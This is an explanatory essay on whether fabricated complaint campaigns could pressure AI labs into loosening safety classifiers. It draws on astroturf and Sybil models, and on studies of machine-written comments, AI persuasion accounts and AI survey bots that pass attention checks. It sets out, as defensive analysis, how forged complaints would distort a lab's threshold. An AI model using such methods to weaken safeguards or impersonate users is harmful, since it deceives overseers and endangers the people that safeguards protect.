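# Fabricated grievance campaigns and pressure on AI labs to loosen safeguards

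## AI safeguards, false refusals and fabricated grievances

Companies that offer AI systems to the public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use safeguards, which are measures that limit what those systems will help with. A company may train the model to refuse certain requests, run an automated filter over conversations, or restrict who can use the product. Safeguards sometimes block a harmless request (a false refusal) or let a harmful one through (a missed harm). People complain about false refusals, often with good reason, and the companies adjust their safeguards in response.

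That responsiveness may be open to abuse. A fabricated grievance is a complaint with an invented author or story, or one falsely presented as independent of other complaints. Language models can write plausible complaints cheaply and in bulk, so someone who wants weaker safeguards might imitate a crowd of frustrated users to get them. Could that work, and how could a lab check complaints before acting on them?

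As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a fabricated campaign demanding looser AI safeguards. The public evidence doesn't show whether nobody has tried one or nobody has noticed one. Related campaigns have been documented, however. In June 2026, OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) described a set of likely inauthentic accounts on X (accounts that misrepresent who runs them or why). They posted variations on a false story that ChatGPT had leaked their data and their lives had suffered as a result. The complaint concerned data security rather than refusals, and OpenAI found no sign that it spread beyond X. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* exposed more than 400 apparent false personas, most of them posing as ordinary Americans. They posted mainly about the export of AI chips to China, generally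 siding with the chipmaker Nvidia, but they also attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to identify the source of the accounts.

Outside AI, the practice is older and much larger. The New York Attorney General found that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of fake comments to a US regulator in 2017 (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). This is usually called astroturfing, which means making a sponsored campaign look like the spontaneous action of many separate people. Walker (2021), in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*, called it a business model that has existed for decades.

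### How a system comes to block a harmless question

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for its Fable 5 model. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past usage for patterns of misuse. During conversations, it also uses safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge to fall in a prohibited area. When a classifier blocks something, the user gets either a refusal or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the request instead.

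Suppose a nursery worker receives a lab report saying that a stool sample grew *Salmonella*. She pastes it into a chatbot and asks what the result means, how the infection spreads and when she can go back to work. Her message is harmless, but it names a pathogen and asks about transmission. A message from someone who meant to make people ill might do the same, and a broad biology filter blocks both. Anthropic's customers had a similar problem in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) listed interpreting lab results among the everyday questions that should cause far fewer fallbacks after an update that August.

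Harmful and harmless requests overlap in content. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions know about this overlap and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a classifier has to separate requests that look alike. If the lab makes the classifier more cautious, false refusals rise and fewer harmful requests get through, while loosening it has the opposite effect. The number of each kind of error depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

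Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These requests make up the safety margin. The margin also reduces the harm from some jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. A user who finds a small gap in the classifier often reaches only material inside the margin, which was unlikely to hurt anyone. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and said it knew this would frustrate people.

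The nursery worker's question falls within that margin. Her complaint would be true and her annoyance fair, but the complaint would not show that the safeguard had malfunctioned, since the lab had chosen to block questions like hers and knew roughly what problems that would cause. She can still tell the lab where the margin causes problems and how serious they are, which the lab may well have underestimated.

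The lab can satisfy her in two ways. It can move the boundary and accept more missed harms, or it can retrain the classifier to tell a patient's question from a dangerous one, which takes longer but need not give up any protection. Anthropic presents its August update mainly as an improvement in telling requests apart, although its own diagram also shows the boundary shifting to allow more requests. Either remedy could resolve a complaint such as "stop blocking lab results", but somebody with bad intentions would want the lab to move the boundary, and to do so quickly.

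Complaints also leave out cases where a model helped with a harmful request, because the person who got the help has no reason to report it. Labs learn of these cases in other ways, such as through a program Anthropic launched on the platform HackerOne, where security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

### Where complaints arrive

Complaints reach a lab through at least seven channels, and these differ a great deal in how much they reveal about the sender.

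| Channel | What the lab can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the product | The account, its history and the exchange that the person rated | Who controls the account, and why they gave the rating |
| Support tickets | An email address, often a payment record, a written account of the problem | Whether the same person has opened other accounts |
| App reviews | A username, a date, a star rating | Any link to a particular request |
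| Forums and social media | A handle, its age, its past posts, who replies to whom | The person's identity, or any link to a particular request |
| Business customers | A contract, a named contact, the volume of use | What the customer's own users were trying to do |
| Journalists | The reporter and the outlet | The source, whom the reporter may be protecting |
| Regulators | An official inquiry, sometimes with complainants' names | How far anyone has checked those names |

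A complaint is substantiated when it is matched to a logged block that reviewers judge to have been a false refusal. Reviewers can often do this with ratings and tickets, which are the closest to the lab's own records. They can do it with a forum post only if the poster agrees to identify the account and the conversation. People can have good reasons not to, especially when the conversation was about their health.

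The public channels nonetheless carry the most pressure. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, the ChatGPT forum on Reddit filled with complaints almost immediately, and OpenAI apologized and brought back GPT-4o, the older model that many users missed, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some of the same users later turned to officials. *GPT-4o Restoration*, a February 2026 report on the model's removal, was addressed to OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. A complaint surge is a rise in complaints well above the usual level for a channel and period. The 2025 surge shows that complaints can lead a company to reverse a decision within days, but it concerned the choice of model, so it is only indirect evidence of what a surge could do to a safeguard.

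### Four questions about a complaint

A lab that receives a complaint can ask whether the person is real, whether the story is true, whether the complaint is independent of the others, and whether the complainant has disclosed any sponsor. In practice, a complaint can be authentic in one of these respects and not in another.

The first thing to establish is whether a different person is behind each complaint, because a single actor can use many false identities to gain the influence of many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Names are a poor guide to this. In the 2017 broadband affair, about 8.5 million of the fake comments carried the names and personal details of real people who knew nothing about them, Law&Crime reported, so a check that the named people existed would have passed them all. On forums, genuine users often post under invented names.

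Fake people can also voice real concerns. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described accounts, probably of Chinese origin, whose operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised the building of data centres. They argued that AI was pushing up household electricity bills, a worry many real Americans share. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) added that OpenAI believed the users were connected to a Chinese government contractor, and that the posts linked to legitimate news stories. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI. A campaign about refusals could work the same way, with an invented patient describing a block that any real patient would run into.

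People who complain sincerely can also be mistaken. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and self-harm, five times each, and had an AI judge score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that chance could easily explain. Crisis detection, which means recognizing that a person may be in danger, rose from 8.41 to 9.20. In a scenario where a minor discloses self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini scored lower on avoiding harmful or overreaching advice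 (9.28 against 9.70) and on reliability, which covers factual accuracy and suitable referrals (8.67 against 8.93).

The study doesn't quite show that the complaint was unfounded. It tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, rather than the full model that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the scale had little room to show a difference. Users may also have meant something by "empathy" that the rubric did not measure. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts and found that users' reasons included relationships built up over long use and the inadequacy of the replacements. Still, a lab that took the complaint literally and tried to restore lost empathy would have been fixing the wrong problem, and restoring the old model would also have brought back its weaker crisis detection.

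It is harder to judge from the outside whether complaints are independent. Six of the accounts in the Nvidia network defended the company's chief executive in nearly the same words, which looks damning next to the other evidence against them, but shared wording proves much less on its own. People who sign a petition or adapt a template letter openly use the same words, and users who hit the same fault on the same morning will describe it alike. The sensible response to copies is to treat the text as one argument while still counting each person who signed it. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations to US government agencies, advises them to remove duplicates from mass comments and to encourage submissions with multiple signatures.

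A campaign can also hide its sponsor. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers whom a marketing firm, Urban Legend, had likely paid to promote AI-related articles, some of which attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Urban Legend declined to comment. The influencers were real people, and some may have believed what they posted, but most of the posts carried no sign of payment, so readers could not know whether money had prompted them.

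### Organised advocacy is not fabrication

Genuine complainants are entitled to organise. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a campaign against OpenAI, described the movement as a global coalition and gave an address for enquiries. Its members had concrete grievances, which *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined in 1,482 posts. One grievance concerned a safeguard. Wu records that from September 2025 OpenAI could switch a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Organising a large number of people to object to that is ordinary advocacy. It would become fabrication if the organisers made up members or testimony, or had a few people pose as many.

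Some campaigns fall between genuine and fabricated. Build American AI, a policy group with funding from an industry-backed political fund, said it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the advertisements that recruited them. Many of the supporters appear to be real people who entered their details on a web page. But the total doesn't show how they were recruited or how much they care, and a lab that received a petition of that size about its safeguards would want to know both.

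Suspicion of fabricated complaints can harm people whose complaints are real. In August 2026 X reported finding 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which 200 posted anti-AI content and amplified the concerns of real US citizens, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. The amplification did not make those concerns less genuine. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, argued that the US government had nonetheless begun to treat ordinary opponents of data centres as instruments of Beijing, and cited a Justice Department warning that anyone furthering a foreign power's goals in public activity must notify the government or risk prosecution. A lab has no such powers, but it can make a similar error if it finds bots in a surge of complaints and dismisses the nursery worker's complaint along with the bots' complaints.

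## What a complaint count can and cannot tell a company

A lab that can't check every complaint may count them instead. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 sessions in a week, each with a different user. Its safeguards wrongly block 10,000 of the sessions (1%), and 200 of the affected users (2%) complain. If the lab knows from experience that about one affected user in 50 complains, it can multiply 200 by 50 and correctly estimate that 10,000 sessions were wrongly blocked.

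Now suppose someone adds 600 forged complaints. The lab receives 800, multiplies by 50 and infers 40,000 false refusals, a rate of 4%, although the safeguards haven't changed. Each forged complaint counts as 50 false refusals because the lab has to allow for the 98% of affected users who stay silent. Forgeries inflate the estimate more when genuine complaints are rarer. If only one affected user in 200 complained, the same 600 forgeries would push the estimate to 13%.

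Genuine complaints can lead to the same error. If a news story led 8% of affected users to complain instead of 2%, the lab would again receive 800 complaints and infer 4%. So a count of 800 might mean that the safeguard has become four times worse, that affected users have become more likely to complain, or that somebody is forging complaints.

### Why effort makes a complaint informative

Political scientists have studied the similar problem of what a leader can learn from the size of a protest. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) assumed that people have private information about a policy and must give something up to act on it. Some extremists protest regardless of what they know, to manipulate the leader. Other extremists stay home and hope the leader decides in ignorance. Moderates who hardly care which policy wins also stay home. Only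 the "activist moderates" base their decision to protest on what they know, so only their turnout is informative. The leader therefore discounts the total turnout for extremists and changes policy if the estimated number of activist moderates protesting passes a threshold.

Like the extremists' protests, forged complaints arrive whether or not the safeguard is too strict. A lab that knew 600 of its 800 complaints were forged could subtract them and still reach the right conclusion about the safeguard. But to do this without knowing the exact number, it needs some idea of how many forgeries to expect. The number of committed people roughly limits the total when each complaint takes a person's time, but cheap text generation removes that limit.

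*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) models a policy maker who sees only the total turnout, which includes a random number of activists who would have come anyway. The paper measures how informative a protest is by dividing the difference between the turnouts expected in the two possible states of the world by the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose a lab wants to know whether its false refusal rate is 1% or 2%, and expects 200 genuine complaints in the first case and 400 in the second, a difference of 200. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the lab can tell from the count which rate is right. If the standard deviation is 600, it can learn very little from the count. A steady 600 forgeries a week would do no harm, because the lab could subtract them.

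Noise can also discourage people from reporting real problems. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, a policy maker who can't learn much from turnout stops responding to it, so informed citizens have less reason to go to the trouble of protesting, and turnout becomes even less informative. Past a certain level of noise, communication can collapse altogether. A forger could add that much noise to a complaint channel without persuading the lab of anything. The collapse would probably be less complete in practice, since plenty of people complain to vent or to get their own problem fixed, even if they expect no change in policy.

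Ekmekci and Lauermann show that complaints are most informative when complaining takes no effort, but only if the policy maker and the citizens want similar enough things, given how good the citizens' information is. Suppose a cautious lab will loosen a safeguard only once it is 90% sure that the safeguard is too strict, while its users would loosen it at anything above 50%. Each user has a personal impression that is right 60% of the time. For a user whose impression is that the safeguard is fine, one more complaint changes the outcome only if the lab is already on the verge of 90%. In that case, even after allowing for their own contrary impression, the user should be about 86% sure that the safeguard is too strict, and so would want to tip the decision. If complaining takes no effort, everyone therefore complains regardless of what they have seen, and the lab learns nothing from the count.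 If it takes some effort, users who think the safeguard is too strict will make more of an effort than the others, and the count becomes informative again.

Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, found that when each person's information is too poor, a petition conveys nothing, however many people sign it. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, preferred evidence from actions that take effort or carry risk to survey answers, which people have little incentive to get right. Clicking a thumbs-down button takes little effort, so it is more like answering a survey than joining a demonstration.

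Making complaints harder to submit would not make the count informative again. A language model can fill out in seconds a form that takes the nursery worker ten minutes, so the extra effort would mostly deter the people the lab wants to hear from.

### When a sponsor pays for the effort

Someone other than the complainant may pay the costs that make a complaint credible. In *Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) modelled a decision-maker who wants a rule to be as strict as the danger warrants, an interest group that knows the danger but would like a somewhat looser rule, and a firm that wants the loosest rule it can get. The firm has no credibility because it would lobby the same way whatever the danger. The group can be credible if lobbying costs it enough.

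In their model, the right strictness θ is either low or high, with equal probability. A decision-maker who chooses strictness p loses (p − θ)², and the group loses (p − θ − δ)², where δ is the group's bias. Lobbying adds l to the group's loss. We can set the two possible values of θ to 1 and 2 and assume the group always wants one unit less than the right strictness, so δ is −1.

- If the danger is low, the right strictness is 1 and the group wants 0. Lobbying gets it a rule of 1 instead of 2, which cuts its loss from 4 to 1, a gain of 3.
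- If the danger is high, the right strictness is 2 and the group wants 1. Lobbying, now misleading, again gets it a rule of 1 instead of 2, which cuts its loss from 1 to 0, a gain of 1.

If lobbying costs between 1 and 3, the group lobbies only when the danger is low, so the decision-maker can believe it. If lobbying costs less than 1, the group lobbies either way. The decision-maker then learns nothing and sets a rule of 1.5, which is too lax when the danger is high and too strict when it is low. Text that is easy to produce pushes the cost of lobbying towards the range below 1.

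Astroturfing leads to the same result in a different way. When the firm knows the danger is high, it secretly pays the group to lobby anyway. A decision-maker who expects this falls back on the compromise rule, so the deception also hurts people with a true case. When the danger is low, they get a rule of 1.5 instead of the 1 they deserved.

The decision-maker can deter the firm by auditing lobbying. Lyon and Maxwell show that the share audited must be at least 1 − S/G, where S is the smallest payment the group would accept and G is what the firm gains from a successful deception. If S is half of G, auditing half is enough. If S is 1% of G, the decision-maker has to audit 99%. As S approaches zero, auditing becomes too expensive and deterrence fails.

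In 2004, a letter-writing campaign was far from free. Lyon and Maxwell quote a public relations executive whose staff wrote letters for people they had reached by phone, some by hand on "little kitty cat stationery", and varied the stamps and envelopes. They also note that a sponsor's costs rise with the number of groups it has to pay. A sponsor that invents complainants doesn't have to pay them, and can use a language model to vary their letters for almost nothing.

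The formula is probably too pessimistic for a lab, though. In the model, a sponsor who gets caught loses the payment and the favourable rule but faces no further penalty. If getting caught also carried a penalty as large as the gain from success, a 50% chance of an audit would deter even a free campaign. The model also has only one group to audit, whereas 600 forged complaints give a lab 600 chances to find one, and a random check of one complaint in 20 would cover about 30 of them. On the other hand, Lyon and Maxwell assume that an audit always reveals a secret payment, and a lab cannot inspect anyone's bank account.

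Lyon and Maxwell also conclude that decision-makers would be better off if sponsors had to disclose what they spend on astroturfing. Early drafts of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 included such a requirement, but it was dropped in committee. They don't think it would have solved the problem, since a firm can also openly pay a group to stay quiet, or to lobby regardless of the facts, and either arrangement makes the group's behaviour uninformative.

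### One person with many names

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two strangers are really two different machines. If no trusted authority vouches for them, the only direct test is to set them a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved that this works badly:

- A machine with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate machine can pass as ten machines.
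- If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, a machine can pass as one identity, free up its resources and pass as the next, without limit.
- If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of false identities can vouch for any number of others.

Without a central authority, a network can rule out false identities only if all machines have nearly equal resources and all the tests run at the same time across the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

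Complaints meet neither condition. They arrive over days or weeks, so one person can pose as an angry nurse on Monday and a frustrated student on Tuesday. On a forum, upvotes and sympathetic replies work as a kind of vouching, and false accounts can vouch for one another. Writing used to serve as a rough version of the puzzles Douceur described, because few people could write 600 detailed complaints in 600 different voices. Language models have made that puzzle easy. False identities were always possible, so the proof doesn't depend on this change, but creating them now takes much less work.

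Within its own product, a lab can act as the central authority that Douceur's network lacked and tie accounts to something scarce, such as a payment method. To do so, it usually relies on another organization's records, and Douceur warned that such a system can lose its protection when that organization changes its practices for unrelated reasons. The lab has no such authority on public forums. Even a perfect identity check would show only that the complainants are different people, and the influencers whom Urban Legend likely paid were also different people.

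### How a false impression loosens a safeguard

To see how complaints could affect a safety classifier, it helps to know how one might decide what to block. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the theory of decisions in which different errors carry different penalties. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_fp the cost of a false refusal and C_fn the cost of a missed harm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

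p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Banks face a mild version of this problem. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, includes an example in which mistaking a bad credit risk for a good one costs five times as much as the reverse. By the formula, the bank should turn down anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad risk.

For dangerous biology, a missed harm might be far worse relative to a false refusal. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the lab should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Close to that threshold, 9,999 of every 10,000 requests it blocks are harmless, so the formula can justify a very wide safety margin.

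Suppose a campaign now convinces the lab that false refusals are five times as bad as it had thought. The threshold rises to about 0.05%, and requests whose probability of harm falls between the old threshold and the new one start to get through. Among 100,000 such requests, each with a 0.03% chance of being harmful, about 30 are harmful and 99,970 are not. If a false refusal counts as one unit of loss, blocking them all loses 99,970 units and allowing them all loses 300,000, or 10,000 for each harmful one. But the lab now counts each false refusal as five units, which raises its estimate for blocking to 499,850, so it wrongly concludes that allowing the requests is better.

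The formula includes the harm from each false refusal but not the number of false refusals. A lab that learns it wrongly blocks 4% of sessions, rather than 1%, should not move the threshold for that reason alone. It might have reason to check whether the classifier overestimates the risk of ordinary requests, or to spend more on a better one. A surge of forged complaints loosens the safeguard if the lab treats their volume as a measure of how much each refusal hurts, an easy mistake when the complaints are vivid. Even a few invented stories of serious hardship could directly inflate the lab's estimate of that harm.

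### Who is in a position to complain

In the example above, blocking the 100,000 requests annoys up to 99,970 people, all of whom can complain. It also protects the people the other 30 requests would have hurt, but they never learn they were in danger, so they don't write to the lab in support of the block. Complaints therefore tend to favour loosening safeguards, even when none are forged.

*A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) points out that policymakers can also learn from people who abstain from political action. If few users complain about a new safeguard when they could have, the lab has some reason to think it isn't much of a nuisance. The lab can't learn this way from people who don't know that a safeguard protected them, so it has to estimate their interests in some other way.

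But labs also come under pressure to tighten safeguards. A harm that becomes public can bring lawsuits and official inquiries and frighten off business customers. One well-documented death may well outweigh many thousands of complaints about refusals. Under the same formula, if public alarm makes a missed harm seem five times as bad as it is, the threshold falls from 0.01% to 0.002%, and the lab blocks many more harmless requests. Some victims of false refusals are silent too. If a classifier delays vaccine research, the patients who would have benefited don't know whom to blame.

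It isn't obvious whether AI labs face more pressure to loosen safeguards or to tighten them, and the answer probably differs between safeguards. Pressure to tighten depends on someone tracing a harm to an AI system, which is easier for a disturbing conversation saved on a phone than for advice that contributed to a crime months later. Complaints about refusals don't require such tracing, so pressure to loosen is likely to be steadier where harms are rare or hard to trace. Pressure to tighten can also be fabricated, as with the invented stories of leaked ChatGPT data.

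We can't use any of these models to estimate how much a forged campaign would influence a real lab. Lyon and Maxwell's decision-maker knows the group's bias and the cost of lobbying, and responds to both without error. Lohmann's leader discounts extremists rationally. A real lab may know much less. It may also care more about bad publicity than about accuracy, in which case a surge of complaints could sway even staff who suspected it was fake. Or it may set its thresholds from its own tests and pay little attention to complaint totals, so that 600 forgeries would achieve almost nothing.

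## Experiments on readers and on feedback systems

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether staff at an AI company can tell forged complaints from genuine ones. But researchers have sent forged messages to legislators, a government agency and ordinary readers, and others have tested how dishonest ratings affect systems that rely on them.

### Letters to legislators and comments to an agency

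In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, professors of government at Cornell University, tested whether US state legislators would respond differently to letters written by people and by a machine. As they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote new letters using the students' letters as examples. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, so each received four or five. They counted replies, reasoning that a busy office wouldn't answer a message that was obviously robotic.

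*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies on education, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Their reply rate was about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

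The students wrote their letters for the experiment, so the study compares two kinds of invented letter and can't show whether legislators answer real constituents more often. It does suggest that a forger could replace human writers with a language model and lose only about a ninth of the replies. A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the letter, because an office may send a stock answer to any polite message. More than four in five letters of each kind got no reply.

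Some legislators later said they recognised fakes by their lack of local detail, and that in small districts an unfamiliar name was enough to identify one. One letter described its author, Rebecca Johnson, as "a single father raising a daughter". Blackwood reports that the researchers think national politicians would find local clues harder to use. A lab with users around the world would have the same difficulty.

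Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes a test on a real government consultation in October 2019. A federal agency had invited comments on Idaho's proposal to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss generated comments with the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, read about 2,000 of them and kept the 1,001 that made the most sense. The agency's website accepted all 1,001 in a little over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss withdrew them as soon as the consultation closed, so the test did not show whether they would have affected the decision.

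Weiss then asked 108 people, who had first shown that they could spot obvious fakes, to classify a sample of the comments as human or machine-written. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They correctly identified 31% of the machine-written comments and 67% of the human ones, so they answered "human" about two-thirds of the time for both kinds.

They also mistook a third of the public's comments for machine output. Typos, misspellings, heavy use of capitals and traces of a template, such as a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]", seem to have misled them. Many genuine complaints have these features. Staff who relied on their impressions could reject the nursery worker's hurried message about her lab results and accept a fluent fake.

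Both experiments used older models. Weiss had to discard about half of GPT-2's comments as incoherent or irrelevant, and GPT-3 sometimes switched sides halfway through a letter on gun control. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so these results probably understate how convincing a forgery could be today.

### Whether forged comments change minds

*Forged Examples as Disinformation* (Zerback and Töpfl, 2021) tested forged user comments beneath online news items on three subjects: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, the use of toxic gas by Russia's ally Syria, and interference in the 2016 US presidential election. A few comments were enough to change readers' perception of public opinion. *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021), a study of 2,353 people, found that pro-Russian comments of this kind could also change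 readers' own opinions and reduce their certainty.

The first effect may matter more to a lab. An employee who reads a few angry threads might conclude that most users are angry, without changing their own view of the safeguard. However, the participants in these studies were judging distant events they could not check, while a lab can look at its own records of what the safeguard blocked.

Both studies also tested whether warning people in advance protects them, an approach psychologists call inoculation. Of the three kinds of warning, the only one that worked rebutted the argument the forged comments later made, and its effect was short-lived. A false story might spread, for example, that a chatbot refuses all questions about insulin. On this evidence, telling staff that some complaints may be fake would do little good. Showing them in advance that the chatbot answers such questions might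 help for a while, but the lab would have to know which false story was coming.

Boman (2023), in *Protecting Against Disinformation*, got more encouraging results in an online experiment in which 534 people saw an astroturfed attack on an organisation. Warning people beforehand protected the organisation better than saying nothing. Warnings that gave explicit details and respected people's freedom to decide could also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to manipulate them. Reactance is useful against a real astroturfing campaign, but a company that wrongly issued such a warning about sincere critics could turn the public against those critics.

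A recent field experiment found that covert persuasion had much less effect than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks, and their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued with them, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

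The covert version lacked opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. A campaign that posts on forums and hopes the lab will notice may have the same problem, but one that writes to the support desk doesn't, because the staff there read complaints as part of their job. But a complaint is a single message, so its writer can't answer the reader's objections as the chatbot could when it argued openly.

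### Recognising machine-written text

Like Weiss's readers, participants in other studies did poorly at the task. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether self-descriptions were written by a person or an AI, and were right 50–52% of the time. In a separate study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%.

Later work tested the kind of text a lab would find on social media. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) asked 250 people to tell AI-written posts from human ones, using short posts on divisive topics such as abortion and Brexit. When the AI posts came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on real tweets, people were right 54% of the time.

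Forgers might also invent the replies. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Participants chose correctly 61% of the time overall, but only 56% when the fake came from Meta's Llama 3 70B. Those who did best mostly mentioned style, for example that the fake discussions were too formal or polite. Forum readers have a harder task because they don't see a genuine discussion alongside the fake one.

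*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examined an experiment with AI-run accounts on a live forum, Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Over four months, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, often adapted to the gender, age or politics they inferred from a user's past posts. The researchers told the moderators after the experiment ended, and the moderators informed users in April 2025. Some users may have been suspicious earlier, but the accounts were able to finish the experiment in a community used to scrutinizing arguments.

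People who work with language models every day do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had such people read 300 articles. The majority vote of the best five misjudged only one, even though some of the AI-written articles had been paraphrased to disguise them. An AI lab could easily find staff with similar experience. But having five people read each of 800 complaints would require 4,000 readings, and a short complaint gives them far less evidence than an article does.

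Software can now do the same job at scale. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate overall and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so a lab could screen 800 complaints of similar length for about $22.

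However, the documents were essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and similar writing. They averaged 751 words, while many complaints are only a few sentences long. Dawkins and colleagues worked with short posts and found that a detector trained on examples could identify up to 99% of those from ordinary models. Accuracy fell sharply for posts from models with extra training on tweets, and detectors did particularly badly when the defender had no access to the model that wrote the posts. A lab facing a careful forger would lack that access. The value of a positive result also depends on how common machine-written complaints are.

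Comparing many complaints at once may reveal more than reading them one by one. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) asked GPT-4 to imitate Reddit users who had discussed the 2016 US election. They could hardly tell the imitations from real comments by eye, but the two groups separated clearly when they converted each comment into a set of numbers representing its meaning. A lab working with unlabelled complaints would find this harder, because the researchers knew which comments were real and used only one model.

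Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the words, not whether the story is true. The nursery worker might ask a chatbot to draft a true complaint because she is tired or writes poor English, while someone else might write an invented one without AI. Desai and colleagues partly address this by asking separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. In a smaller sample, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99.3% of the texts that combined human ideas with AI prose. But a person can also supply the ideas for a false complaint, and no judgement about the text alone can establish that a chatbot blocked a particular request.

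The same tools can also expose genuine complainants. Using only the text, Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A lab that ran such checks on anonymous complaints might identify people who had good reason to hide their names.

### Surveys as a check on complaints

A lab that doubts the complaints it receives could survey its users instead, which would also reach people who never complain, but the survey would have to reach real people. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that kept up a consistent persona and remembered its earlier answers. In 6,000 trials, it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents. It also got past questions designed to expose machines.

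Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few were enough because the polls were close. A small number of fake responses can also distort a survey about false refusals, because false refusals are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 real users (1%) report a false refusal. If 50 fake respondents join and all report one, the apparent rate rises to 5.7% (60 of 1,050).

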